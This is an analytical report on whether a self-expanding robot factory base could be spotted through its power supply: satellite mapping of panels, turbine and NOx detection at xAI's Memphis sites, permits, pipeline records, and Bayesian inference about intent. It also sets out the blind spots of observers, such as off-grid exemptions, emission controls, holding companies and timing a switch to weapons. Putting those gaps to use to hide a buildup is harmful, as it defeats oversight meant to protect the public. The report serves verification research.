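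Cutting off a gas supply can stop a base within hours or days, whereas a panel embargo stops only its growth. The panels it already owns would keep working for decades and its batteries for ten to twenty years. Suppliers can sometimes disable equipment after delivery, but only if the equipment can receive commands from its maker. In November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and displayed a message that they were not approved for use there.

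A stockpile could keep the base growing through an embargo, but it would be expensive. To keep doubling every 11 months for two years, a 100 MW base would need to stockpile another 2.2 GW of panels and 6.3 GWh of batteries. These would cost about $2.3 billion to buy and install, nearly four times as much as the base's existing power plant. For a 1 GW base, the cost would be $23 billion. Panels keep well in a warehouse, but batteries slowly lose capacity even when unused. A stockpile therefore makes sense for gaining time while the base builds its own panel factories.

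Those factories are slow to build, even for a rich company. Tesla aimed to have 100 GW a year of solar manufacturing in the United States before 2028. Its proposed plant in Texas, which would make everything from silicon ingots to finished panels, would cost $10 billion and start commercial production in early 2029 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's $10B solar factory could get 35 years of tax breaks*). Tesla had not yet committed to building it. The company also plans a $3.1 billion polysilicon plant by 2030 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *Tesla plans US$3.1 billion polysilicon facility in Texas by 2030*). The reference base would need far smaller plants at first, and robots might build them faster, but Tesla's timelines suggest that a base should start on its own factories two or three years before it expects to need them.

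Most of the machines for such factories also come from China. Tesla's reported supplier of ingot-growing machines is the Chinese company Jingsheng, which a Chinese-owned competitor has sued in Texas over patents (Lambert 2026, *Tesla's solar factory dragged into patent war between Chinese suppliers*). New American tariffs on imported polysilicon would also raise costs for an American base that made its own wafers but bought the silicon (Norman 2026, *Section 232 may offer 'limited prospects' for US solar wafer capacity*).

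There are a few suppliers outside China. SpaceX has ordered a complete cell production line from the German company Singulus, for delivery in the first half of 2027. The cells are for satellites, but Singulus says the partners plan to scale up to more than 100 GW of production equipment, according to pressetext's *Großauftrag von SpaceX für Produktionsanlagen zur Herstellung fortschrittlicher HJT-Solarzellen*. SpaceX lent or gave Singulus money twice in 2026, according to Evertiq's *Singulus to supply HJT solar cell line to SpaceX* (2026). A private group could do the same if it had enough money and could wait more than a year for its first line.

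A base could also make older PERC cells, which are not among the technologies that AsiaOne lists. Used PERC lines should be easy to find because the industry has a surplus of outdated factories. PERC cells take less energy to make but are less efficient, so making each kilowatt of panels would take about 7 percent more energy. That would add only about two weeks to each doubling of the base, so controls on the most advanced solar technology would do little to slow a base that could still buy older production lines.

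An embargo would do the most damage if it came when the base needed more panels and batteries than small orders could supply but could not yet make its own. If it came at 1 GW, a base with its own working factories would take about six years to reach 10 GW, instead of three with unlimited purchases. A base without factories would have to build them first, and until they opened it could expand its power supply only by burning more fuel.

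## What satellites and sensors can see

Nearly all the energy a factory uses leaves it as heat. Motors, computers and furnaces warm the air, the cooling water or the product, which then cools. A base that refines its own metal stores up to a fifth of the energy it uses as chemical energy in the steel and aluminium, but one that buys its metal stores almost none. At its starting size, the reference base therefore gives off about 100 MW of heat around the clock. If it runs on gas, its turbines give off another 150 MW, mostly through their exhaust.

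Factory heat is hard to pick out from orbit by day. If the factories cover half a square kilometre, 100 MW of heat comes to 200 watts per square metre, while midday desert sun delivers about 1,000. The contrast is better at night. The two American Landsat satellites record heat in pixels 100 metres across, and one passes over a given place every eight days, but they normally take images in the morning. Turbine exhaust is far hotter than a factory roof, but a stack a few metres wide fills only a tiny part of a Landsat pixel.

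### Mapping solar panels

Solar panels have to be open to the sky, which makes a solar-powered base much easier to find. In *A global inventory of photovoltaic solar energy generating units*, Kruitwagen, Story and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to recognise panels in images from two satellite systems. Europe's Sentinel-2 has pixels 10 metres across and passes over about every five days. It also records infrared light, which helps distinguish panels from other dark surfaces. The commercial SPOT satellites have 1.5-metre pixels, which show the panels' outlines more precisely. One set of networks picked out as many candidates as possible, another removed false ones, and people checked the rest by hand.

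The search found 68,661 sites in 131 countries. Kruitwagen and colleagues tested it on 122 regions where they had labelled the panels themselves. For sites larger than 10,000 square metres, or about 600 kW, 98.6 percent of the detections were real, and the search found 90 percent of the real sites. The reference base's first 12 square kilometres of panels would cover 1,200 times that minimum area. The search doesn't depend on anyone reporting a plant, so it also finds off-grid and behind-the-meter ones. Only 43 percent of the sites matched entries in the public databases the researchers checked.

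The search covered 48.4 percent of the Earth's land, everywhere within about 7 km of where people live. That area contained 99.9 percent of the capacity in a validation set, but the set started from plants in a public database, so this figure is weak evidence about unlisted plants in empty desert. The search took about two months. The same technology could have covered the rest of the land with more computing and more images.

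The energy analysis group TransitionZero built on this method to make a map that it updates every quarter. TransitionZero's *A year of solar acceleration* (2026) reports 1,246 GW of panels at more than 106,800 sites, including 2,085 sites added in the last quarter of 2025. The average site is about 12 MW, so the reference base's first plant would be 50 times the average size. A Chinese Academy of Sciences team has since combined TransitionZero's map with two others to outline large solar plants worldwide at 10-metre resolution for the period 2019 to 2025, according to SIAT's *Global 10m Resolution PV Power Plant Dataset (2019-2025)*.

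Panel area also gives a good estimate of a base's power. TransitionZero's *Solar Asset Mapper* lists 29,793 square kilometres of solar farms with a capacity of 1,185 GW, or 40 MW per square kilometre, compared with the 50 MW assumed for the reference base. An observer using both ratios would estimate the base's panel capacity at 480 to 600 MW. With a capacity factor of 22 percent, the panels would produce an average of 105 to 130 MW, close to the roughly 100 MW the factories use. If the base doubled every 1.75 years, it would add about 10 percent to its panels each quarter, so a few editions of the map would also show its growth rate.

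### Counting hot turbines at Memphis

Gas turbines take up much less land, so observers need sharper images to count them. According to the Federation of American Scientists report *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, pixels of 50 centimetres or less are enough to identify turbines by their round exhaust stacks and square air filters. These images show how many turbines a site has, but not how many are running. A thermal camera can help estimate that number because it records the infrared light that hot surfaces give off.

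The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal group that opposed xAI's turbines in Memphis, used both kinds of image. According to SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, photographs from a flight on 9 April 2025 showed 35 turbines, while xAI had sought a permit for 15. Mayor Paul Young replied that only 15 were on and that the company was storing the others at the site. WREG, a local broadcaster, reports that he had spoken to xAI before giving those numbers.

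SELC then commissioned a second flight with a thermal camera. The new images showed 33 turbines giving off significant heat, according to Kerr (2025) in *Elon Musk’s xAI accused of pollution over Memphis supercomputer*. Kerr describes the first images as satellite pictures, but SELC and FAS both say they came from an aircraft.

xAI, the mayor and the county health department did not answer Kerr's requests for comment. The public replies from the company's side concerned permits, not the number of turbines running. A speaker for xAI's side argued in a webinar that temporary sources could stay for up to 364 days without one, according to Willison (2025). County officials cited the same exemption. In June, xAI said the units were "operating in compliance with all applicable laws", as Sainz (2025), in *Elon Musk is spending billions on an enormous supercomputer facility in Memphis*, reports.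 By then a new substation was supplying the site with 150 MW. Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) announced that about half of the operating turbines would stay until a second substation was ready.

The thermal images were good evidence against the claim that only 15 turbines were on. They were much weaker evidence of how much electricity the site was generating, because they covered only one moment, a turbine at half power is still very hot, and one that has just stopped takes time to cool. At Southaven, drone images showed 15 turbines running. Public records give a rough check on that count. According to Floodlight, they show that xAI had used 18 of its 27 turbines there since November.

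### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Data centres release a lot of heat from a small building, so most large ones have rows of cooling equipment outside or on the roof. Epoch AI uses this equipment to estimate how much power they can draw. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, its analysts buy images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, identify the type of cooling, and count the units and their fans. A model based on the specifications of hundreds of products converts the number and size of the fans into cooling capacity. The analysts then calculate:

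IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computers use. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment. Peak PUE is the site's maximum total power divided by its maximum IT power, and Epoch AI normally assumes it is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google data centre in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit document implied. Its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the other reference values it had. That range probably understates the model's error, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the reference data. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, though the product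 specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two.

Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a bigger error. Epoch AI first estimated a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin at 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. Its analysts had used the model for cooling towers on equipment that turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's first Memphis data centre was better but still imprecise. FAS reports that the calculations gave 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published expected capacity of 300 MW.

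The method would need recalibrating for a robot factory. A machining hall spreads its heat over a much larger floor than a data centre does, so ordinary roof ventilation can remove more of it. Even some Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside, and Epoch AI's model does not cover them. Cooling equipment would therefore be a better guide to the base's computers than to its machine tools.

### Measuring exhaust gases

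Turbines also produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), because the heat of the flame makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine. One of them, nitrogen dioxide, absorbs sunlight in a pattern that satellites can detect. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) used this pattern to measure the exhaust from xAI's plant in Southaven. The data came from TEMPO, a NASA instrument that scans North America every daylight hour. Each pixel covers 2 by 4.5 km, an area much larger than the plant.

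A single hourly image is too noisy to show the plume reliably. Gauld and colleagues therefore discarded cloudy scenes and those with light wind, rotated the rest so that the wind always blew in the same direction, and averaged them over two weeks. They subtracted the pollution TEMPO had recorded before the turbines arrived, then multiplied the remaining gas in the plume by the wind speed to find the emission rate. When they tested the method on seven power plants that measure NOx in their stacks, its results were too low by an average factor of 1.78, so they corrected the Southaven figures accordingly.

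The analysis first detected the plume in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kg of NOx an hour. Emissions averaged about 870 kg an hour from March to mid-August 2026. The permit for xAI's permanent plant implies about 47 kg an hour for all 41 turbines, which would be too little for this analysis to detect. Those turbines will have selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which uses ammonia and a catalyst to remove most of the NOx.

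Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, found the same plume by a different method. They compared each TEMPO scan with scans from the same hour and date in the two previous years. Relative to the surrounding area, nitrogen dioxide within 5 km of the turbines rose by about half of its earlier average from April to July 2026. Data from a second satellite instrument, TROPOMI, confirmed the rise and showed that it was the most unusual among 656 American urban locations.

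Qiang and colleagues also searched the contiguous United States without giving the program any locations to check. Southaven ranked first or second in every version of the search that could rank it, and only a Colorado wildfire ranked higher. In August and September it came first among 227,072 grid cells. But the signal was small while the plant had less than 0.7 GW of turbines.

The two studies agree that the plume exists but disagree about its size. Qiang and colleagues calculated emissions from the list of turbines, their expected emission rates and operating time, and got 216 kg an hour for April to July, about a quarter of the satellite estimate. Gas deliveries from mid-July to September implied 181 to 309 kg an hour. The correction for low readings cannot explain the whole gap, because the uncorrected satellite average was still 489 kg an hour. Either the turbines emit much more than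 expected, or the satellite method overestimates emissions near a city. Estimating a plant's power from its NOx emissions could therefore be wrong by a factor of four.

TEMPO covers only North America, but South Korea's GEMS instrument makes similar hourly measurements over much of Asia, and Europe launched Sentinel-4 in 2025 to do the same there. Elsewhere, observers rely on instruments such as TROPOMI, which pass over about once a day. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA, 2026) mapped NOx sources in Indonesia using pixels of 3.5 to 5.5 km and measurements with an uncertainty of 25 to 60 percent. That is enough to identify large power plants, but not individual smokestacks. Small factories are even harder to monitor. *Space to Policy* (2024) explains that a typical brick kiln, about 200 metres across, is too small and emits too little for these instruments to show whether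 it has opened or closed.

Other instruments have much smaller pixels but cover less ground. EMIT, on the International Space Station, has 60-metre pixels. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026) describes software that finds nitrogen dioxide plumes from power plants in EMIT images, though many of its false alarms occur over water, river deltas and oxbow lakes. The Tanager-1 satellite has 30-metre pixels. *Satellite observations of nitrous oxide emissions from adipic acid production* (2026) uses Tanager-1 data and notes that carbon dioxide measurements made with similar methods agree well with smokestack monitors.

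Carbon dioxide is a useful signature because SCR does not remove it, but the air already contains so much that a small plume is hard to pick out. The reference base's turbines would emit about 45 tonnes an hour at the start and 4,500 at 10 GW, compared with about 1,800 for a 2 GW coal plant.

Analysts can also estimate a plant's output from its visible steam. *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (2025) describes models trained to do this using hourly records of electricity generation in the United States, Europe and Australia. The models work only at plants with certain cooling towers or wet exhaust scrubbers. Such plants make up 4 percent of the world's plants but produce about 43 percent of the carbon dioxide from generating power with fuels other than biomass. A simple-cycle gas turbine has neither feature, so Climate TRACE would assume that it runs as much as the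 average gas plant in its country.

Satellites can also help find a gas supply by detecting leaks of methane, the main component of natural gas, from wells and pipelines. *Machine Learning for Methane Detection and Quantification from Space* (2024) gives detection limits in good conditions of 25,000 kg an hour for the TROPOMI instrument, 1,000 to 5,000 for Sentinel-2 and Landsat, and 100 to 500 for Germany's EnMAP. The reference base would burn about 16,000 kg of gas an hour at 100 MW. EnMAP might detect a 1 percent leak at a single point, about 160 kg an hour, but Sentinel-2 would not.

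### Construction, pipelines and lights

Observers can often see construction before a site uses any power. Sentinel-2's free images are sharp enough to show cleared land, new roads and large buildings. FAS used them, along with sharper images, to follow a data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates with a planned capacity of 100 MW, the same as the reference base's starting load. An image from 14 October 2024, one day before the developer announced the start of work, shows the site's outline and disturbed ground. In April 2025 the developer said the steel structures were complete, but images from that month show parts of the foundations still missing.

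Pipelines are easiest to see during construction too. The reference base's first pipe would be 20 to 25 cm across, but to bury one, crews usually clear a strip at least 15 metres wide, which is wider than a Sentinel-2 pixel. The trench disappears once they refill it, though a straight gap through trees can last for years.

Night lighting gives a poorer estimate of how much power a site uses, because lamps account for a tiny share of a factory's electricity and robots need less light than people do. American weather satellites record it every night in pixels about 750 metres across, so they could still show that a new industrial site had appeared in a dark area.

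### Detecting the reference base

The table compares the base with published detection levels. The NOx ranges use emission rates for turbines without SCR of 0.46 kg per megawatt-hour (Qiang and colleagues) and 0.93 (Gauld and colleagues). The second figure assumes that the Southaven turbines always ran at full power, so the true rate would be higher if they ran below it. Qiang and colleagues give 0.04 for turbines with SCR.

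| Signature | Published detection level | 100 MW base | 10 GW base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 0.01 km² (90% of sites found) | 12 km² | 1,200 km² |
| NOx from turbines without SCR | 530 kg an hour, detected near Memphis | 46–93 kg an hour | 4,600–9,300 kg an hour |
| NOx from turbines with SCR | 530 kg an hour, detected near Memphis | 4 kg an hour | 400 kg an hour |
| Methane, if 1% of the gas leaks | 100–500 kg an hour (EnMAP) | 160 kg an hour | 16,000 kg an hour |

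A solar-powered base is well above the detection level from the start. At 10 GW its panels would cover about 12 million Sentinel-2 pixels.

A 100 MW base running on gas would probably not show up in TEMPO's nitrogen dioxide data, even without pollution controls, because it would emit less than a fifth of the detection level of 530 kg an hour. That level comes from the edge of a large city, and a plant in cleaner air might be detectable at a lower rate. An observer with a sharp image of the right place could still count the base's six turbines.

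A 10 GW gas-powered base on one site would be easy to detect. Without SCR, it would emit at least ten times as much NOx as Southaven did. With SCR, its NOx would be close to the level that Gauld and colleagues first detected, but it would still have more than 400 turbines of 25 MW each, covering about 4 square kilometres at the density of xAI's permanent plant.

### What observers are looking for

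A satellite can record a site for months before anyone examines the data. xAI's first Southaven turbines arrived in August 2025. SELC says the first public sign that they were running came in November, when neighbours complained about the noise. Scientific American reports that the plant's low-frequency noise could be four to 16 times as loud as the usual background noise in a quiet suburb. TEMPO's data contained a detectable plume by December, but Gauld and colleagues did not publish their analysis until August 2026. Qiang and colleagues' national search, which could have found the plant without a tip, followed that November.

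The Memphis turbines were discovered in much the same way, when residents reported them before SELC sent up an aircraft. FAS concludes that optical satellite images are better for tracking construction at known sites than for discovering data centres. Epoch AI finds most of its sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. It estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent, and warns that the database misses many data centres below 100 MW.

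Cost explains part of this. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, according to FAS. At that price, ignoring minimum orders, imaging a suspected site of 12 square kilometres would cost about $180, while imaging the whole contiguous United States once would cost about $120 million. Governments have their own satellites, some better than anything on the market, so the published results show the least that a state could detect.

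Solar is the exception, because TransitionZero already searches for new panels worldwide every quarter. A 100 MW base on solar power would probably appear on its map within months, but as one more solar farm among more than 100,000. Someone would still have to notice that the power went to factories next door. By the last doubling, the base would be adding an average of about 4 GW of panels a quarter, equal to 7 percent of the worldwide growth the map recorded in the last quarter of 2025.

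## What records show and whether energy use reveals purpose

Satellite images can show how big a power plant is, but they seldom show who owns it or what it powers. Documents sometimes show this. A base with no utility connection doesn't have to apply for one, but it still has to buy land and equipment. If it burns gas, it also needs a fuel supply and normally an air permit.

### Records that exist without a utility

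The table shows who sees each record in the United States, and when.

| Record | First to see it | When | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment order | Manufacturer | Months or years before delivery | Only if a company announces it or reports it to investors |
| Land purchase | County records office | At the sale | Usually within weeks, under the buyer's registered name |
| Air permit | State regulator | Before construction, if the owner applies | Usually during the review |
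| Gas contract | Pipeline company | Before deliveries begin | Yes for interstate pipelines, often no for others |
| Import record | Customs | Before the ship docks | Within days or weeks for most sea freight |
| Form 860 | Federal energy statisticians | January or February each year | Later that year, for grid-connected plants only |

Air permits usually give the most detail about a gas plant, because the application lists the turbines and their maximum emissions. The reference base's turbines would emit 400 to 800 tonnes of NOx a year without SCR. A new simple-cycle plant that could emit more than about 230 tonnes normally needs a major construction permit, which involves public comment. SCR would cut the base's emissions to about 35 tonnes, so it would usually need only a simpler state permit. Solar panels need no air permit, but American builders generally need a stormwater permit to clear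 more than an acre, and the desert base would cover about 3,000 acres.

Permit records can be incomplete because the rules don't always require a permit or public notice. Mississippi told xAI that its trailer-mounted turbines didn't need permits. Cleanview reports that a 2025 Ohio law lets the state approve behind-the-meter plants within 45 days, with no public notice or hearing.

Public records showed the turbines planned for a project in Pecos County, Texas, a year before they connected the project to Amazon. The developer applied for an air permit in August 2025 and received it in January 2026. According to Thomas (2026), in *Scoop*, the permit covers 35 turbines with a combined capacity of up to 7.65 GW, with no grid connection at first. Amazon's name did not appear until August 2026, when the company filed state construction documents for three data centre buildings. Cleanview, which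 Thomas runs, found cleared land in a satellite image taken in July, and Amazon then confirmed that it had bought the site.

Permits can also mislead anyone estimating power use. The Pecos County permit allows 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. All 35 turbines would emit that much if they ran at full power all year, at the emission rate assumed for the reference base's turbines. But the permit also gives a normal output of 5 GW, so an estimate based on permitted emissions would be about 50 percent too high.

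The most complete public list of American power plants comes from Form 860, an annual survey by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Owners report each plant's coordinates, generators, batteries and gas pipelines. The survey covers plants of 1 MW or more, but only if the generators or the site they serve can draw power from the grid or deliver power to it. Planned gas and solar plants that will meet both requirements must report up to five years before they open. An off-grid base would not have to file even at 10 GW, while a factory with a 2 MW generator and a utility line would. EIA's Form 923, which records generation and fuel use, has the same two requirements.

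Data centres may soon have to report more about their energy use. According to the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, EIA planned to follow two pilot surveys of data centres' energy use with a mandatory national survey. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026) asks Congress to require separate figures for computers, cooling and different kinds of AI work. Neither the survey nor the proposal would cover a robot factory. EIA surveys a sample of manufacturers every four years, including about power they generate themselves, but it keeps individual answers confidential.

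Gas records can show how much power a plant actually produces. Federal rules require interstate pipelines to publish the volumes they schedule each day and their firm contracts, including the customer and delivery point. A steady 20 million cubic feet a day at one delivery point implies about 100 MW of generation. Pipelines that stay within one state often publish much less. If a base had its own gas wells, they would appear in the production reports that states collect from operators.

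Equipment makers are often the first outsiders to learn of a project, because buyers reserve turbines years ahead. Cleanview traced 29 aeroderivative turbines, nearly 1 GW in all, to two orders that the developer Crusoe placed in December 2024 and June 2025. But order records are spread across a growing number of manufacturers. SemiAnalysis counts 22 with off-grid data centre orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier.

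Customs records would cover most of a solar base's first purchases if it imported them. Its panels would fill about 1,400 shipping containers and its batteries another 340. Imports on that scale would stand out for a company with no history in solar power, but not for an established developer.

Land records show the buyer's name, but outsiders may not recognize it. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains that developers often work through holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC, for as long as possible.

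### How trackers found the data centre plants

Cleanview built its list of behind-the-meter plants mostly from these documents. Its staff read hundreds of permits, company filings and press releases, searched the air permits for turbine models, and checked construction progress in satellite images.

| Count | Number | Planned and operating capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanview, February 2026 | 46 data centres | 56 GW |
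| Cleanview, June 2026 | 59 data centres | About 90 GW |
| Cleanview, latest | 116 power plants | 127 GW |

Little of this capacity exists yet. In June, about 2 GW was operating and 1.1 GW was under construction, while 60 percent of the total was still only announced or in early planning. Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, reports that by October operating capacity had nearly doubled and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled.

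A second count suggests that the early lists were incomplete. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that in March, BloombergNEF found 115 planned projects worldwide, almost 90 percent of them in the United States. That is about 100 American projects, while Cleanview's published count at the time was 46. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, but both organisations worked from permits, news and company statements, so one probably missed many projects that the other found.

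Press coverage is an even less reliable guide. Thomas describes a plant in West Jordan, Utah, that began operating with almost no media attention, although it is one of the largest of its kind in the country.

These trackers have an easier job than someone looking for a hostile factory base. Data centre developers need tenants and investors, so most eventually publicise their projects. Cleanview also looks specifically for data centres, so its list could omit a robot factory's turbines even if their permit were in the same state database.

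### Reading Soviet electricity

The Soviet Union published far less than the United States does. It classified information about electricity in the Urals, where it had several nuclear plants, and it censored articles and restricted travel there. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how the CIA still estimated the plants' power use.

In 1958 Charles Reeves, a power engineer working for the agency, found a magazine photograph of the region's electrical control room. A diagram of the network covered one wall, with tape over the names and meters. Reeves recognised one power station from its unusual arrangement of lines, which he had seen in a Soviet trade journal, and worked outwards from there. A Soviet book mentioned a 102-mile line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk". Reeves measured that distance along the railway and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, where the Soviets enriched uranium.

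The work took about five months and drew on more than 100 Soviet publications, along with balloon photographs and reports from returned prisoners of war. In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the enrichment plant used 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 percent. Images taken by a U-2 spy plane that July showed the estimate was only about 10 percent too high.

Reeves also found that a closed site near Nizhnyaya Tura used as much as 100 MW, the same as the reference base at its starting size. The site made and stored nuclear weapons, but its electricity use did not reveal this.

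Reeves could trace power lines because the sites shared a regional grid. An off-grid base has no lines to the outside, so an analyst would have to estimate its power from its generators, panels or fuel. China today publishes much more than the Soviet Union did, and Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) includes a map of the country's AI data centres. But a widely used worldwide estimate of large data centres is probably too low, partly because it misses Chinese sites, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

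### Why enrichment became harder to spot

Electricity was a good clue to Soviet uranium enrichment because the method used, gaseous diffusion, needed so much of it. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, and reactors and bombs need a higher share of the slightly lighter uranium-235. In gaseous diffusion, compressors push a uranium gas through porous barriers. The lighter molecules pass through a little faster, but each barrier separates so little that the gas has to be pumped again and again through a long series of them. The American diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was the largest industrial building in the world when it was built, and its need for electricity helped determine its location, according to IEER (2005).

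The CIA used this need to decide where to look. Gresham writes that Lowenhaupt, who led the agency's nuclear targeting, chose areas where new hydroelectric dams had more generating capacity and water than local users needed.

Centrifuges, which spin the gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall, removed most of that clue because they use far less electricity. *Separative Work Unit Requirements for Uranium Enrichment from 0.711% to 3.5% U-235* (Ratcliffe, 2025) gives 2,400 to 2,500 kWh per unit of enrichment work by diffusion and about 50 kWh by centrifuge. At those rates, centrifuges could have done the Soviet plant's work with about 18 MW instead of 900 MW. France's Georges Besse II, a centrifuge plant that replaced a diffusion plant, can do 7.5 million units of work a year, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. At the same rates, that would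 take about 43 MW by centrifuge and 2.1 GW by diffusion.

A robot base is unlikely to improve its energy efficiency as much as uranium enrichment did. The switch to centrifuges cut the energy needed for a given amount of enrichment by 98 percent, while steelmakers have cut their energy use per tonne by only about 60 percent since the 1960s. If the base kept doubling in size, its growth would soon outweigh savings like those in steelmaking.

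The enrichment case offers less support for inferring a site's purpose from its energy use. Few industries used 1,000 MW at one site in 1959, and analysts already suspected Verkh Neyvinsk of enrichment. A 100 MW load today could belong to a data centre, a small smelter, a chemical works or many other businesses.

### Power as a sign of hidden data centres

Finding undeclared data centres is a closely related problem for researchers who study how to verify agreements on AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) propose monitoring both power grids and off-grid generation. They estimate that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI processors draw about 130 MW, a little more than the reference base draws at the start. They also caution that a country might be able to generate that much power covertly, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers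 can already generate as much.

Scher and colleagues (2025) are more confident in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, arguing that a site with more than 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one a tenth of that size. They would send inspectors to any site with unusually high power use to find out what the power is for. This might include every aluminium smelter, in case an owner had secretly turned one into a data centre.

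Koopmanschap and Barten are more doubtful about what power data can show. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW around the clock, which a utility can easily see. But between 335 and 1,325 known data centres worldwide draw more than that, as do many cryptocurrency mines, paper mills, chemical plants and university campuses, and their demand can be just as steady. Off-grid generation removes a site from utility data altogether, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own power may make this normal.

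*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests also using suppliers' records, because data centres need many specialised parts besides chips. Such records can show who owns equipment without showing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but located only 15 percent of all the chips in particular data centres. Tracing a robot base's purchases would be harder, because steel, motors and solar panels have far more suppliers than advanced chips.

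Over time, though, a growing factory base should become easier to find than a hidden data centre. Scher and Thiergart report that AI chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as they did the year before. If that continued for five years, the computing that now takes 130 MW would need about 12 MW. A base that doubled every 1.75 years would grow from 100 MW to more than 700 MW in the same period.

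### How little a power plant says about intent

Suppose an authority has a list of 200 large private power sites, and one of them has owners who plan to make weapons and seize power. Each site has a 1 in 200 chance of being that site. Finding a power plant at a site doesn't change that chance, because all 200 sites have power plants.

The authority needs a sign that is more common at hostile sites. Bayes' rule gives the effect of finding one:

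new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the sign appears at hostile sites than at ordinary ones. The starting odds that a site is hostile are 1 to 199. A sign with a ratio of 10 raises them to 10 to 199, a probability of 10 / 209, or about 5 percent.

A 5 percent chance is enough to justify visiting a factory, but far too low to justify seizing it. If the hostile site always shows the sign and a tenth of the ordinary ones do, the authority has about 21 sites to inspect instead of 200. A second sign of the same strength would raise the probability to 33 percent, and a third to 83 percent, but only if the signs are independent. Often they are not. For example, a company might both buy land through a holding company and turn visitors away simply because it is worried about competitors.

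The share of sites that are hostile matters just as much, and nobody knows it. If one site in 20,000 were hostile, a sign 10 times as common at hostile sites as at others would raise the probability that a site is hostile from 0.005 percent to about 0.05 percent.

Shipments might reveal a site's purpose better than its power use does. The reference base would take in about 180,000 tonnes of steel and aluminium a year if it bought its metal, but would ship out fewer than 30,000 tonnes of machinery if it reinvested 80 percent of its output. Most factories have to sell nearly everything they make to pay their bills, so a site that kept taking in metal and sold little would be unusual. An ordinary company could have a reason for this, such as a large expansion, but that would be fairly easy to check.

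A large base would be hard to overlook, as people who expect energy use to expose a buildup argue. Its panels or turbines would be visible, and it would leave records with suppliers and landowners even if it never filed a Form 860. Others argue that its purpose would be hidden among ordinary industry, and the growth of off-grid data centres has strengthened their case. In early 2024, a private 100 MW gas plant with no utility connection would have been unusual in the United States. Now it would be smaller than most plants on Cleanview's list, which average about 1.1 GW.

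On present evidence, the second view is more convincing for a 100 MW base, unless someone inspects the site. Power data could put the site on a list, but that list would also include many legitimate businesses.

### What growth over time adds

Most industrial sites grow to a planned size and then stop. A self-expanding base would keep doubling, so several years of power records would be much more informative than a single measurement.

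The first few doublings would look fairly normal, since xAI's Southaven plant and Indonesia's Morowali park also grew severalfold, for obvious commercial reasons. The reference base would take almost six years to reach 1 GW at its central rate, or about three years if it bought all its panels and batteries.

By then it would have far fewer sites to blend in with. As an illustration, if 90 percent of hostile bases and 5 percent of ordinary sites were still doubling at the same rate after three doublings, the likelihood ratio would be 18. Together with the earlier sign, this would raise the probability in the 200-site example from 5 percent to 47 percent. At 10 GW there would be almost no ordinary sites to compare it with, since even the planned Pecos County plant has a capacity of only 7.65 GW. An authority could inspect every site of that size.

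To use this evidence, the authority would have to add up all of an owner's sites, because a company can expand by opening new factories while each existing one stays the same size. Land records under different company names would make the total harder to work out.

The bigger weakness is that a base could become dangerous before its growth looked unusual. At 100 MW, it could already make 146,000 humanoid robots a year with a tenth of its output. If its owners then switched the factories from making more factories to making weapons, power use would level off, as it does when an ordinary site reaches its planned size. An analyst watching only the power data would probably become less worried.
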